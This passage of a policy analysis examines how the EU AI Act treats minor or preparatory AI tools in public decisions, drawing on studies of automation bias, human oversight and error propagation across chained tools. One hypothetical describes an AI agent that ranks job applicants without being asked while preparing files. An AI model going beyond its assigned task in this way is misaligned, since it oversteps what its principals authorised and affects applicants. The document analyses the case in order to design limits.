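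A tool that compares a draft judgment with the case file looks for conflicts with the evidence rather than with other decisions. For example, it might flag that the draft puts a meeting in May when both witnesses said March. Like other tools that flag contradictions in finished work, it could count as improving a completed human activity.

Such a comparison does not pull the judge towards past practice, and if it changes her mind, it probably does so for a good reason. But if her draft is unfinished and she is still deciding whom to believe, a list of passages that contradict it becomes part of her assessment.

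Alerts that prompt immediate action are neither flags for a second look nor preparatory tasks. Suppose a system tells a border officer that a traveller's route is unusual, and the officer takes the traveller aside for questioning. The officer had not completed any assessment that the system could compare with earlier ones. The alert is also about a specific person and is meant to make the officer act, so it is not preparatory in the Commission's sense. If it predicts how the traveller will behave, it also involves profiling.

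### Exposing inconsistent human decisions

Human decisions vary enough to justify some kind of check. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports a study by Uhl and Pickett in which judges chose widely different sentences for identical cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that a small formula can often capture a judge's decisions, but the formula differs from judge to judge. A defendant's treatment therefore depends partly on which judge hears the case.

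Amsterdam found a bias of this kind almost by accident, when it tested its caseworkers as a benchmark for Smart Check. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to the caseworkers' screening. Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city was also choosing a biased process.

Patterns across many decisions are more informative than a single unusual one. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion), Wu (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing and found that the judge hearing the case accounted for 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to common practice, a few departed from it significantly, and fewer still did so for several offences. Wu proposes respecting the discretion of judges near the norm and focusing on the outliers, especially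 those who deviate for more than one offence.

Looking for patterns across a judge's cases is better than sending a warning about every unusual judgment. One harsh sentence may reflect an unusually serious crime. If a judge is much harsher than her colleagues in hundreds of comparable cases, the seriousness of the crimes is a less likely explanation. Someone still has to read a sample of her judgments, because she may be the one applying the law correctly.

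An anonymised audit can show that a court is inconsistent, but an audit that identifies individual judges is more useful because it also shows whose judgments to read. That kind of audit is harder to exempt under the AI Act, because software that singles out a judge may amount to profiling, as may software that checks a named teacher's grading. A court could still use it as a high-risk system, with the duties that follow, which seems reasonable for a tool that could damage a judge's career. A court that wants to avoid those duties could publish the spread of sentences without names and have senior judges review a random sample of all judges' decisions.

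## How much influence human review removes

In almost every process described so far, a person makes the final decision. That person could undo a tool's effect on the case by rereading the transcript, opening the other folders or dismissing the flag. Human review does not take a system out of the high-risk class, but it may well reduce the system's influence. If reviewers caught nearly every error, the legislators would be right that most minor tasks don't materially influence decisions, however often the tools made mistakes.

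### What a reviewer needs

To correct an error, a reviewer needs access to the original material, time to study it, the competence to recognise a mistake and the authority to decide differently. She also needs a reason to look, since few people reread fifty pages unless they suspect an error.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and an organisation cannot escape the restriction just by having someone approve every result. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the official guidelines, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes it meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists expertise among the things a reviewer should have.

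Review by experts does little if they don't have time to use their expertise. According to ProPublica, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payments.

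Spending 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials takes 100 hours, whereas spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors. The software made a clerical comparison, but it produced a denial awaiting a signature, which goes further than any of the exempted tasks. The case is still relevant to those tasks because it shows that a qualified person's signature can be very weak evidence that she reviewed anything.

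A weakness in one condition limits the benefit of improving the others. Suppose that in 100 asylum cases, a summary omits a fact that should change the outcome. Caseworkers reread the full transcript in 30 of these cases, notice the fact in 80% of those, and act on it in 90% of the cases where they notice it. They correct about 22 decisions (100 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9), and 78 stay wrong. Training them to notice the fact in every transcript they reread would raise corrections only to 27, while rereading twice as many transcripts would raise them to 43.

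These numbers are invented, but rereading only 30% of the transcripts is plausible. The physicians who could use an AI summary of patients' records looked beyond it for about 30% of questions.

### Errors that a careful reviewer can miss

Reviewers miss some errors even with plenty of time. Whether they can find an error depends on what they would need to compare the tool's output with.

| Error | What would reveal it | Can the reviewer of one case find it? |
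|---|---|---|
| A summary contains a false sentence | The passage in the transcript | Yes, by checking that sentence |
| A summary omits a fact | The whole transcript | Only by rereading all of it |
| A transcript contains a wrong word | The recording | Only if the office kept the recording |
| A search misses a job applicant | The other applications | No, because she never sees the applicant |
| Summaries make one group's problems sound milder | Summaries of many similar cases | No |

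Carefully checking a summary can therefore catch errors only in the facts that the tool selected. Having the original in view does not always help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of radiologists, who always have the complete scan in front of them. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the typical radiologist's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked less at the cancers in these cases.

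This result matters for minor tasks because the damage came from something the tool did not point out. A summary or a set of highlighted passages could reduce attention to the rest of the text in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a radiologist may take an unmarked scan as a finding that the patient is healthy, whereas an asylum summary contains no finding on whether the applicant deserves protection.

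### Automation bias, anchoring and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong output or, as Green (2022) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, to fail to act because the system gave no alert. In data, it would show up as a higher error rate among reviewers who receive a wrong output than among those who receive no output. To test whether reviewers defer more to a machine than to a human expert, researchers can also give some reviewers the same advice under an expert's name.

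Anchoring occurs when an initial number or impression pulls a later judgement towards it, even if the person does not accept it. Suppose officials must decide how many hours of home care a woman needs. Half of them receive a file that opens with an outdated estimate of 20 hours, and the others see an estimate of 10. If the first group awards 16 hours on average and the second 13, the higher estimate has raised the average award by three hours compared with the lower one, even if no official adopted either figure.

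Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs. Officials who do this would respond differently to the same advice about different groups. For example, they might accept 70% of the negative assessments of applicants from one group and 50% of those from another, even though the evidence is equally strong. An overall acceptance rate of 60% would not show the difference.

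Two experiments on teacher evaluation tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Neither experiment found automation bias. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants tended to follow the prediction when it was negative and the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did so about equally whether they believed the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

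These experiments weaken the assumption that people defer more to machines than to other people. If a caseworker would rely just as much on a colleague's notes, replacing them with an equally good AI summary may not change her decisions. But the results are not reassuring about fairness, because a reviewer who rejects advice only when it surprises her will leave some groups less protected than others. Green describes a similar pattern in American courts, where judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

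### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provides much stronger evidence of deference. In its experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for classifying breast scans, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. For each scan they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of these ratings were wrong.

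Inexperienced radiologists rated almost 80% of scans correctly when given a correct suggestion, but less than 20% when given a wrong one, according to Inside Precision Medicine. In the most experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of practice, accuracy fell from 82% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones. Experience greatly reduced the influence of wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

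The drop overstates the harm from wrong suggestions if correct suggestions also raised accuracy. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points rather than 60. That would still be a very large effect on people who had the original image and the training to interpret it.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

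Real judges might take more care than participants in a laboratory experiment, whose mistakes can't send anyone to jail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky's bail law to study real judges.

After an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge to describe the case and could also report whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. This rating came from a simple checklist that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The judge then decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

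Albright used data on about 131,000 cases to compare how decisions changed for defendants who now received a recommendation with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who did not. Lenient decisions became about 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had already done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 30% would rise to about 40%.

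A judge who already knew the risk level learned nothing new from the recommendation. Albright suggests that it influenced her by sharing the blame for a bad outcome. In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail if

chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct.

Suppose money bail leads to detention in half of such cases, and each detention does 15 points of damage to the judge's reputation. Suppose also that 10% of defendants released without money bail go on to commit misconduct, which does 100 points of damage. The expected damage is 7.5 points with money bail and 10 without it, so the judge requires money bail. If she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, the damage from misconduct might fall to 60 points. The expected damage without money bail is then 6 points, so she releases the defendant without it, although her view of the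 defendant has not changed.

Other evidence from Kentucky points the other way. The American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms there and in Virginia that used risk tools to jail fewer low-risk offenders. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This does not necessarily contradict Albright, who measured whether judges demanded money. Some defendants can pay and go home, so a judge who stops demanding money from them does not change who stays in jail.

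Judges who override a recommendation remove its influence but do not necessarily improve the decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. An office that often overrides its software might seem to qualify for an exemption that depends on the software having little influence, but defendants would care more about whether the overrides were right.

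### Job centres in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk entered information from an interview, and the software calculated a score and proposed a group. The clerk could accept the proposed group without giving a reason, but had to give one to change it.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that job centre clerks changed just under 1% of the profiling results. Later figures put the share below 4%. Many clerks lacked the time to consider each result, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Trust in the software does not seem to explain the low rate, since 44% of job centres called the profiling useless for their daily work.

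Yet the clerks were less passive than these figures suggest, which is one reason agreement rates can mislead. Some clerks influenced the result by choosing different answers when they filled in the questionnaire. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found such hidden workarounds and concluded that the clerks' reluctance to override the software depended on policy and how each office worked. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, adds professional and technological factors.

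An office can therefore improve review by changing the conditions reviewers work under. One easy change would be to require a short reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that agreeing no longer takes less paperwork. This might help little if clerks can paste the same sentence into every file. Making disagreement easy is also not enough, since in Kentucky it took only a few spoken words and the recommendation still had a large effect.

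### What the evidence implies for filing, summarising and flagging

Most of these tools gave scores, recommendations or ready-made results, which the exemption does not cover. The mammography experiment therefore does not show that a document sorter would mislead half of experienced officials.

The Kentucky results support part of the European Commission's approach. If a recommendation has a large effect on judges who already know the risk level, barring exempt tools from recommending an outcome removes an important source of influence. Albright cites similar evidence from Hausman (2024). The US immigration authority released about half as many people after its software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

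But a recommendation is easier to review than a well-organised file, because the reviewer knows what she is supposed to question. A judge who hears "release without money bail" can consider why this defendant might be an exception, whereas an official who opens a folder without the employer's letter has no proposal to examine. Review may therefore remove a smaller share of errors in minor tasks than in recommendations, even if the errors in minor tasks matter less often.

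How far the evidence carries over depends on the task.

- **Filing and extraction.** The usual tests of automation bias say little about these tasks, since there is no advice to follow. The better comparison is with errors in clerical calculations. Albright cites an earlier study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake affected the actual sentences, so judges did not fully correct the arithmetic. A wrong date in a database might survive review in the same way, although it does not come with a recommended sentence.
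- **Summarising.** Here the evidence on attention is more relevant. In simulated court decisions that Green reviews, seeing a risk assessment led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A summary that opens with an applicant's inconsistent dates could similarly make consistency seem more important than it is, without giving a score. The experiments do not show how large this effect would be.
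- **Flagging.** This task is closest to the tools that researchers have tested, because a flag tells the reviewer that something needs attention. The fall in detected cancers suggests that a missing flag can do as much harm as a wrong one. A deviation flag can also increase the personal cost of an unusual decision, much as Kentucky's recommendation reduced the cost of leniency.

Professionals do not always accept what a language model writes. In the 2025 trial with scientific reviewers, almost three quarters of those who received comments left their reviews unchanged. But these reviewers already knew the paper and had formed an opinion before the comments arrived, whereas a caseworker who starts with a summary does not yet know the case or have an opinion on it.

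Albright's explanation may also apply to summaries. If an office tells its caseworkers to use a summary tool, a caseworker who overlooks a fact can say the summary omitted it. That makes skipping the transcript less risky for her, even if she does not particularly trust the tool. The office could remove this excuse by making clear that she remains responsible for the whole file, but only if it also gives her time to read it.

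### Training, warnings and showing the source

The evidence is disappointing for three commonly suggested safeguards: training staff, warning them about errors and showing them the source text.

Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. One likely reason is that a general warning does not identify which outputs are wrong. If 5% of summaries omit something important, a caseworker who heeds the warning must reread twenty transcripts, on average, to find one. After several weeks without finding an error, she may reasonably decide to spend her time elsewhere.

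According to a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggests showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment did not test these remedies, and other research casts doubt on two of them. In studies that Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong advice. Greater insight into how a model worked also made people worse at detecting its errors.

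Accountability can also backfire. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges who faced competitive elections. They were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before an election, and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Public pressure seems to have made the judges choose the decision that was easier to defend, without improving their judgment of risk.

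Accountability might work better if supervisors assessed how a caseworker reached her decision instead of how it turned out. They could ask which parts of the transcript she read and why she considered an inconsistency important. This would reward her for checking the transcript, whereas blaming her for a bad outcome encourages her to follow the tool.

Caseworkers need the source text to check the tool's output. But links to the source do little to reveal omissions, because an omitted sentence has no link. Having the source available protects the applicant only if someone reads the part that the tool left out.

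Caseworkers who read the full transcript as well as the summary would lose the time that the tool saves. Judging by the time savings in the British pilot, caseworkers there needed about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the summary and 49 with it. An office that requires both has little reason to buy the tool, except to help staff find passages again.

A quicker option is to have caseworkers decide a random tenth of cases from the full transcript and open the summary only afterwards. If this took 23 extra minutes per selected case, it would add an average of 2.3 minutes across all cases. The other applicants would get no direct protection, but the office would learn what kinds of fact its tool tends to leave out. It could then ask caseworkers to check for specific facts, such as mentions of relatives in detention, which is more useful than warning them that summaries may contain errors.

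The order of reading also matters when reading everything would take too long. A caseworker could read the applicant's own account of why he fled and write down what she needs to find out before she opens the summary. She might then notice if the summary fails to answer one of her questions. This seems promising, but an office would need to test it before relying on it.

### Green's critique of human oversight

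Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions without any human involvement, others require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume reviewers can tell good advice from bad, an ability most people do not have. Reviewers often follow wrong advice and reject good advice, so adding a reviewer does not reliably protect anyone.

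The second part of the argument is that a policy of human oversight can make a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and that the official who used the system gets the blame when it causes harm. For example, managers in an asylum office could buy a summary tool, give each caseworker forty files, and then hold one caseworker responsible for the one omission she missed because she had the formal power to correct it, even though they decided how much time she had to do so.

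The evidence is more mixed than this argument suggests. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The teacher experiments found no automation bias, and incarceration results from Kentucky and Virginia show that judges can largely resist a tool. These findings contradict any general claim that people follow machines, although resisting a tool is not the same as overseeing it well.

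Most of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, which are hard to check when the decision is made. A bail judge cannot look up whether a defendant will miss court next month, but a clerk can check a duplicate match by comparing two photographs, and a lawyer can check a licence number by calling the bar association. People are probably much better at overseeing tools whose mistakes they can verify in a minute, as long as the mistakes appear in what they are shown. This supports exempting duplicate detectors and register checks more than it supports exempting summaries and searches.

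Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. The whole procedure would be excessive for a spell-checker, but it is reasonable to ask for evidence of working oversight for any tool whose safety depends on a reviewer. Gathering that evidence need not take much work. An office that relies on clerks to catch false duplicate matches could give them 200 pairs of records with known answers and count how many false matches they miss.

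## Several minor tasks in one decision process

Testing clerks on cases with known answers shows how well they catch one tool's errors. But many files pass through several tools before anyone decides, and some tools work on the output of others. Together, the tools can therefore change many decisions even if each one changes very few.

### Adding up small effects

If an office uses AI for five tasks, and each task changes the outcome in 2% of cases, the combined effect depends on how much those cases overlap.

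| Overlap | Cases in which at least one task changes the outcome |
|---|---|
| All five tasks affect the same cases | 2% |
| The tasks affect cases independently | 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% |
| No two tasks affect the same case | 5 × 2% = 10% |

An office that decides 20,000 cases a year would have between 400 and 2,000 such cases. The true figure is probably lower than the estimate that assumes independent errors, because a blurred scan or a rare language causes problems for several tools at once. The errors then affect fewer people, but often the same kinds of people.

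Fewer cases may end differently, because a later change can reverse an earlier one. A summary that omits a threat might turn a grant of asylum into a refusal, and a country report found by a search tool might turn it back into a grant. If grant and refusal are the only outcomes and the changes are independent, the final outcome differs only when the number of changes is odd. That happens in (1 − 0.96⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 9.2% of cases, so chance reversals hardly matter when changes are rare. A step designed to catch earlier errors can matter much more.

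The combined effect can also exceed 10% if the office measured each task's 2% separately, with people doing the other four. Suppose a woman submits a hospital letter and a doctor's form, either of which would be enough to prove her disability. The filing tool misplaces the letter and the summary omits the form. Neither error alone would have changed the decision, but together they lead the office to deny her the benefit. Separate tests of the two tools would count no effect in her case.

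### One error that looks like three sources

Suppose passengers are owed compensation when their flight arrives at least three hours late, and a court receives thousands of claims for this compensation. An extraction tool misreads a delay of 3 hours 40 minutes as 2 hours 40 minutes. A search tool uses that figure to find similar cases and returns twelve claims over delays of less than three hours, all of which judges dismissed. A drafting tool then supplies the court's standard paragraph for dismissing a claim.

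The judge now has a recorded fact, a consistent line of decisions and a text that fits both. All three agree because they depend on the same misread digit. The twelve decisions are real and may well be correct, so reading them would not reveal the mistake.

Agreement between independent tools would be strong evidence. If three tools each made errors in 5% of cases independently, all three would be wrong in about one case in 8,000. But if the search and drafting tools build on the fact that the first tool extracted, all three go wrong together in one case in 20.

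*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of how errors can multiply across steps. Step t fails at a rate of about q × (1 + c)^(t − 1), where q is a step's failure rate when everything before it is correct and c measures how much earlier errors raise the failure rate of later steps. With q = 2% and c = 0.5, the rate rises from 2% at the first step to about 10% at the fifth. The value of c is invented, and the paper does not fit the model to data.

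In this model, the additional failures occur only in cases that already contain an error, so the share of cases with at least one error stays at 9.6%. Those cases now contain more errors, which may appear to confirm one another.

### An experiment with 346 planted errors

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured what happens to errors in a chain of language models. The first model copied figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the last reviewed it. Each model after the first received only the previous model's text. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures right after the copying step. They then asked GPT-4o to find suspicious claims at each stage, without giving it the correct figures.

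| Text that GPT-4o examined | Planted errors it detected |
|---|---|
| Copied figures | 72.0% |
| Calculations | 60.4% |
| Written report | 53.2% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% |

The researchers illustrate the decline with Boeing's costs. If the first model gives them as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, the next model calculates an increase of 8.3%, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The reviewer, who has no filings to consult, approves the reasoning.

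In another experiment, the researchers varied where they checked the figures. Without any check, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report. A check at the end left 58.4%, while checks after every handoff left 16.2%. The check right after the copying step caught 75.4% of the errors, nearly as many as the 76.9% caught by all the checks together.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because no model came after the end check to correct any errors it detected, whereas an office could send a faulty report back. The fall in detection from 72% to 51% is better evidence for checking early, though less dramatic.

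In the experiment, almost 40% of the errors disappeared without any check. In about a third of the cases that early checks caught, the next model dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one. The experiment used planted numerical errors, financial reports and models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the rates for asylum or benefit files could be quite different.

A late error can do more harm than an early one. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a small model's solutions to school maths problems. A wrong number in the last of four steps reduced accuracy by about 52%, compared with 15% for one in the second step. A late error leaves the model little chance to recover. An office therefore has reason to check the extracted facts before other tools use them and to check the final text against the original documents.

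### The combined-system rule

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats the parts of a complex AI system as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting its product into modules that each look harmless.

A procedural or preparatory component can remain exempt if it is separable and does not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. The law firm Freshfields calls this a "limited carve-out". A program that books hearing rooms would qualify, but the extraction tool in the airline example would not, because the delay it records determines which precedents the search tool finds. Taken literally, this condition disqualifies a lot of preparatory software, since preparation is usually meant to feed the assessment.

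The draft is less clear about AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps themselves. In paragraph 75, the European Commission applies the rule to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 can be read as denying the exemption to any tool within a complex interconnected system, whatever its purpose. On that reading, a program that renames files would lose its exemption as soon as an agent could use it. The more sensible reading keeps the condition that the actions together serve a high-risk purpose, as the law firm Arthur Cox does in its summary.

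### Repetitive court cases

The European Commission illustrates the rule with a system for judges who handle many similar cases. It extracts facts from each claim, groups claims with similar facts, searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning, and suggests text for the new decision based on how the earlier cases ended. The Commission considers the whole system high-risk, although a tool that only extracted facts and grouped claims could be exempt as preparatory.

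This result is sound, but the case is easy because a component that suggests text based on earlier outcomes would probably be high-risk by itself. The example therefore shows that an exempt component can lose its exemption by joining a high-risk system, but it doesn't show when several minor components become high-risk together.

A harder case can be built from tools that the European Commission treats as exempt or outside the high-risk use:

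- Speech recognition turns a witness's "thirteenth" into "thirtieth".
- A tool that arranges the evidence by date now puts a meeting after the signing of a contract instead of before it.
- The judge drafts her decision on that basis, and a tool that compares the draft with the file finds no factual question that she has overlooked, because the file contains the same error.

None of these tools recommends anything, yet together they could change who wins.

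Whether the combined-system rule applies seems to depend on how the court connects the tools. They plausibly form a more complex system if one product passes the transcript automatically from tool to tool, but probably not if the judge opens three separate programs. The error spreads in the same way in both cases.

### Tools from different providers

A provider's correct classification of its tool may no longer hold after a customer buys another AI system. The European Commission says its conclusion about court transcription could be different if another AI system summarises the transcripts or selects the key arguments. The company that sold the transcription software may never learn that the customer has added such a system.

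*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the legal division between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer assembles a system from other people's parts. Article 25 of the AI Act partly addresses this by placing a provider's duties on any organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A court that connects three minor tools may do none of these, since it can use each tool exactly according to its instructions.

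The Act's general definition of a provider partly fills this gap. If the combination is a new AI system that the court has developed and put into service under its own name, the court is the provider. That reading is natural when the court's IT department connects the tools, but strained when a judge copies text from one window to another, because nobody has developed anything.

A court that takes on the provider's role also needs information about the component tools. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a 2026 amendment to Article 25 that helps. When a customer changes a system's purpose and makes it high-risk, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and how it fails, and give access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt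 its system into a high-risk one, so every supplier has an incentive to say this in its manual. The duty also may not arise if the court has not changed any tool's purpose.

Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty a "many-hands problem", in which several organisations shape what the system does and none knows all the risks. The Act's main roles do not cover some suppliers, such as companies that maintain the outside tools an agent uses, and the Act relies mostly on contracts to get information from them.

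### One assistant for every step

A general-purpose assistant can do all the tasks without any visible connection between tools. Over an afternoon, a caseworker might make several requests that each look minor, asking it to list the dates in an interview, find similar decisions, summarise the applicant's account and improve the wording of her reasons for the decision.

If she makes them in one conversation, the assistant bases its later answers partly on its earlier ones. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes the same trade-off in chains of agents, where accumulated text helps later agents refine an answer but also passes on factual errors. Asking the assistant to check its own summary is a weak safeguard, because whatever led it to omit a fact may lead it to miss that fact again.

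If the assistant's provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses, an office that uses the assistant to examine asylum claims has arguably changed the assistant's purpose and become its provider. The exclusion may also release the original provider from its duty to help the office. The office would then have to fulfil all of a provider's duties with very little of the information it needs.

The office might not even know that a caseworker is using an assistant this way, since she can start without telling her manager. The draft does not settle whether her choice counts as the office's. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle that question.

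### Agents that choose their own steps

The AI Act does not define AI agents, and as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about them (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The Commission did not explain in its later draft how to classify an agent whose steps differ from case to case.

Suppose an employer tells an agent to get 300 job applications ready for Monday. The agent extracts the applicants' experience, finds that the list is too long to read comfortably and puts the ten best matches at the top, although nobody asked for a ranking. The provider may have honestly described the product as a tool for preparing files, but it had to write that description before the agent chose to rank the applicants.

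A provider that wants the exemption could limit what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits outside the language model, and listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An agent without permission to reorder the applications cannot put ten of them at the top. It might still write "strongest candidates" in a summary, so the provider would also have to restrict the form of its output.

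*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that most unrecoverable failures in a chain of models began with a flawed plan in the first step. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, introduced errors into about 11% of its plans on one set of problems and 40% on another. If an agent shows its plan before it starts, an official can at least see whether the plan includes ranking people or skipping the appendices.

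### Who has to notice

The office that uses the tools is usually the only organisation that can see all of them. Yet it has no deployer duties for exempt tools, so it has little legal reason to examine the combination until that combination is already high-risk. The European Commission encourages deployers to look up each exempt tool in the EU database, but separate entries for five tools may not show how one office has connected them.

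Gowling WLG reads the draft as placing responsibility across the full system instead of on isolated components. That is a reasonable aim, but if every supplier shares the responsibility, each can assume that another has done the assessment. It would be clearer to assign the assessment to whoever connects the tools, whether that is the office or a contractor. That party would record which tool uses which output and reconsider the classification whenever it adds a tool.

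For five tools, this record might fit on one page. It would also show which facts several later tools use, and those are the most useful to check. In the airline example, a clerk who checked the extracted delay against the original claim would also have corrected the search results and the draft.

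## Thresholds of influence in other laws

The AI Act exempts certain tasks on the assumption that they do not materially influence decisions. Other laws set different thresholds for how much influence brings a tool under the law, from almost any assistance to nearly replacing the person who decides. The table lists them roughly from lowest to highest.

| Law | Status | Influence needed for the law to apply |
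|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force for federal bodies | The system makes an administrative decision or a "related assessment" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | The system works in a listed field, such as hiring or lending, and may significantly affect people's rights |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Repealed in May 2026 | The output assists a decision and could alter it |
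| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), after the SCHUFA judgment | In force | Another organisation "draws strongly" on an automated score |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | The output is the only criterion, outweighs every other one or overrules them |
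| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025 | The output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Virginia's HB 2094 | Vetoed in March 2025 | The output is the principal basis for a decision and could alter it |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | In force | The decision involves no "meaningful human involvement" |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Start on 1 January 2027 | The output replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it |

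The order is approximate because the laws use different tests. New York City's test is the weight of the output relative to other criteria, Colorado's is the output's effect on the outcome, and California's and the UK's depend on what the human does. A tool can therefore fall under a law with a high threshold but not under one with a lower threshold.

Even within one law, giving an AI score more weight does not always lead to more regulation. Suppose a New York employer gives an AI score 30% of the weight in hiring and four other criteria 17.5% each. The law applies, because the score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer raises the score's weight to 45% and gives the remaining 55% to an interview, the law no longer applies.

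Canada's low threshold is a useful comparison for the AI Act. A "related assessment" includes work that feeds into an official's decision, such as a risk rating, so a Canadian department cannot avoid the directive merely because an official makes the decision later. It is less clear whether a neutral summary counts as an assessment. The low threshold is easier to justify because the directive scales its duties to a system's likely impact, so systems that cross it don't necessarily face heavy duties.

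The Virginia legislature's bill combined a high threshold with exemptions for the same four kinds of task as the AI Act. It defined "principal basis" as using an output without human review or meaningful consideration by a person. A tool that prepares a file for an official to study would rarely meet that definition, so the four exemptions would have added little. The federal "principal basis", in its ordinary sense, is broader because an official can consider an output carefully and still base her decision mainly on it.

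### The SCHUFA judgment

The most important ruling on preparatory work is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

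The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU split the article into three conditions:

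- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing, including profiling.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling.
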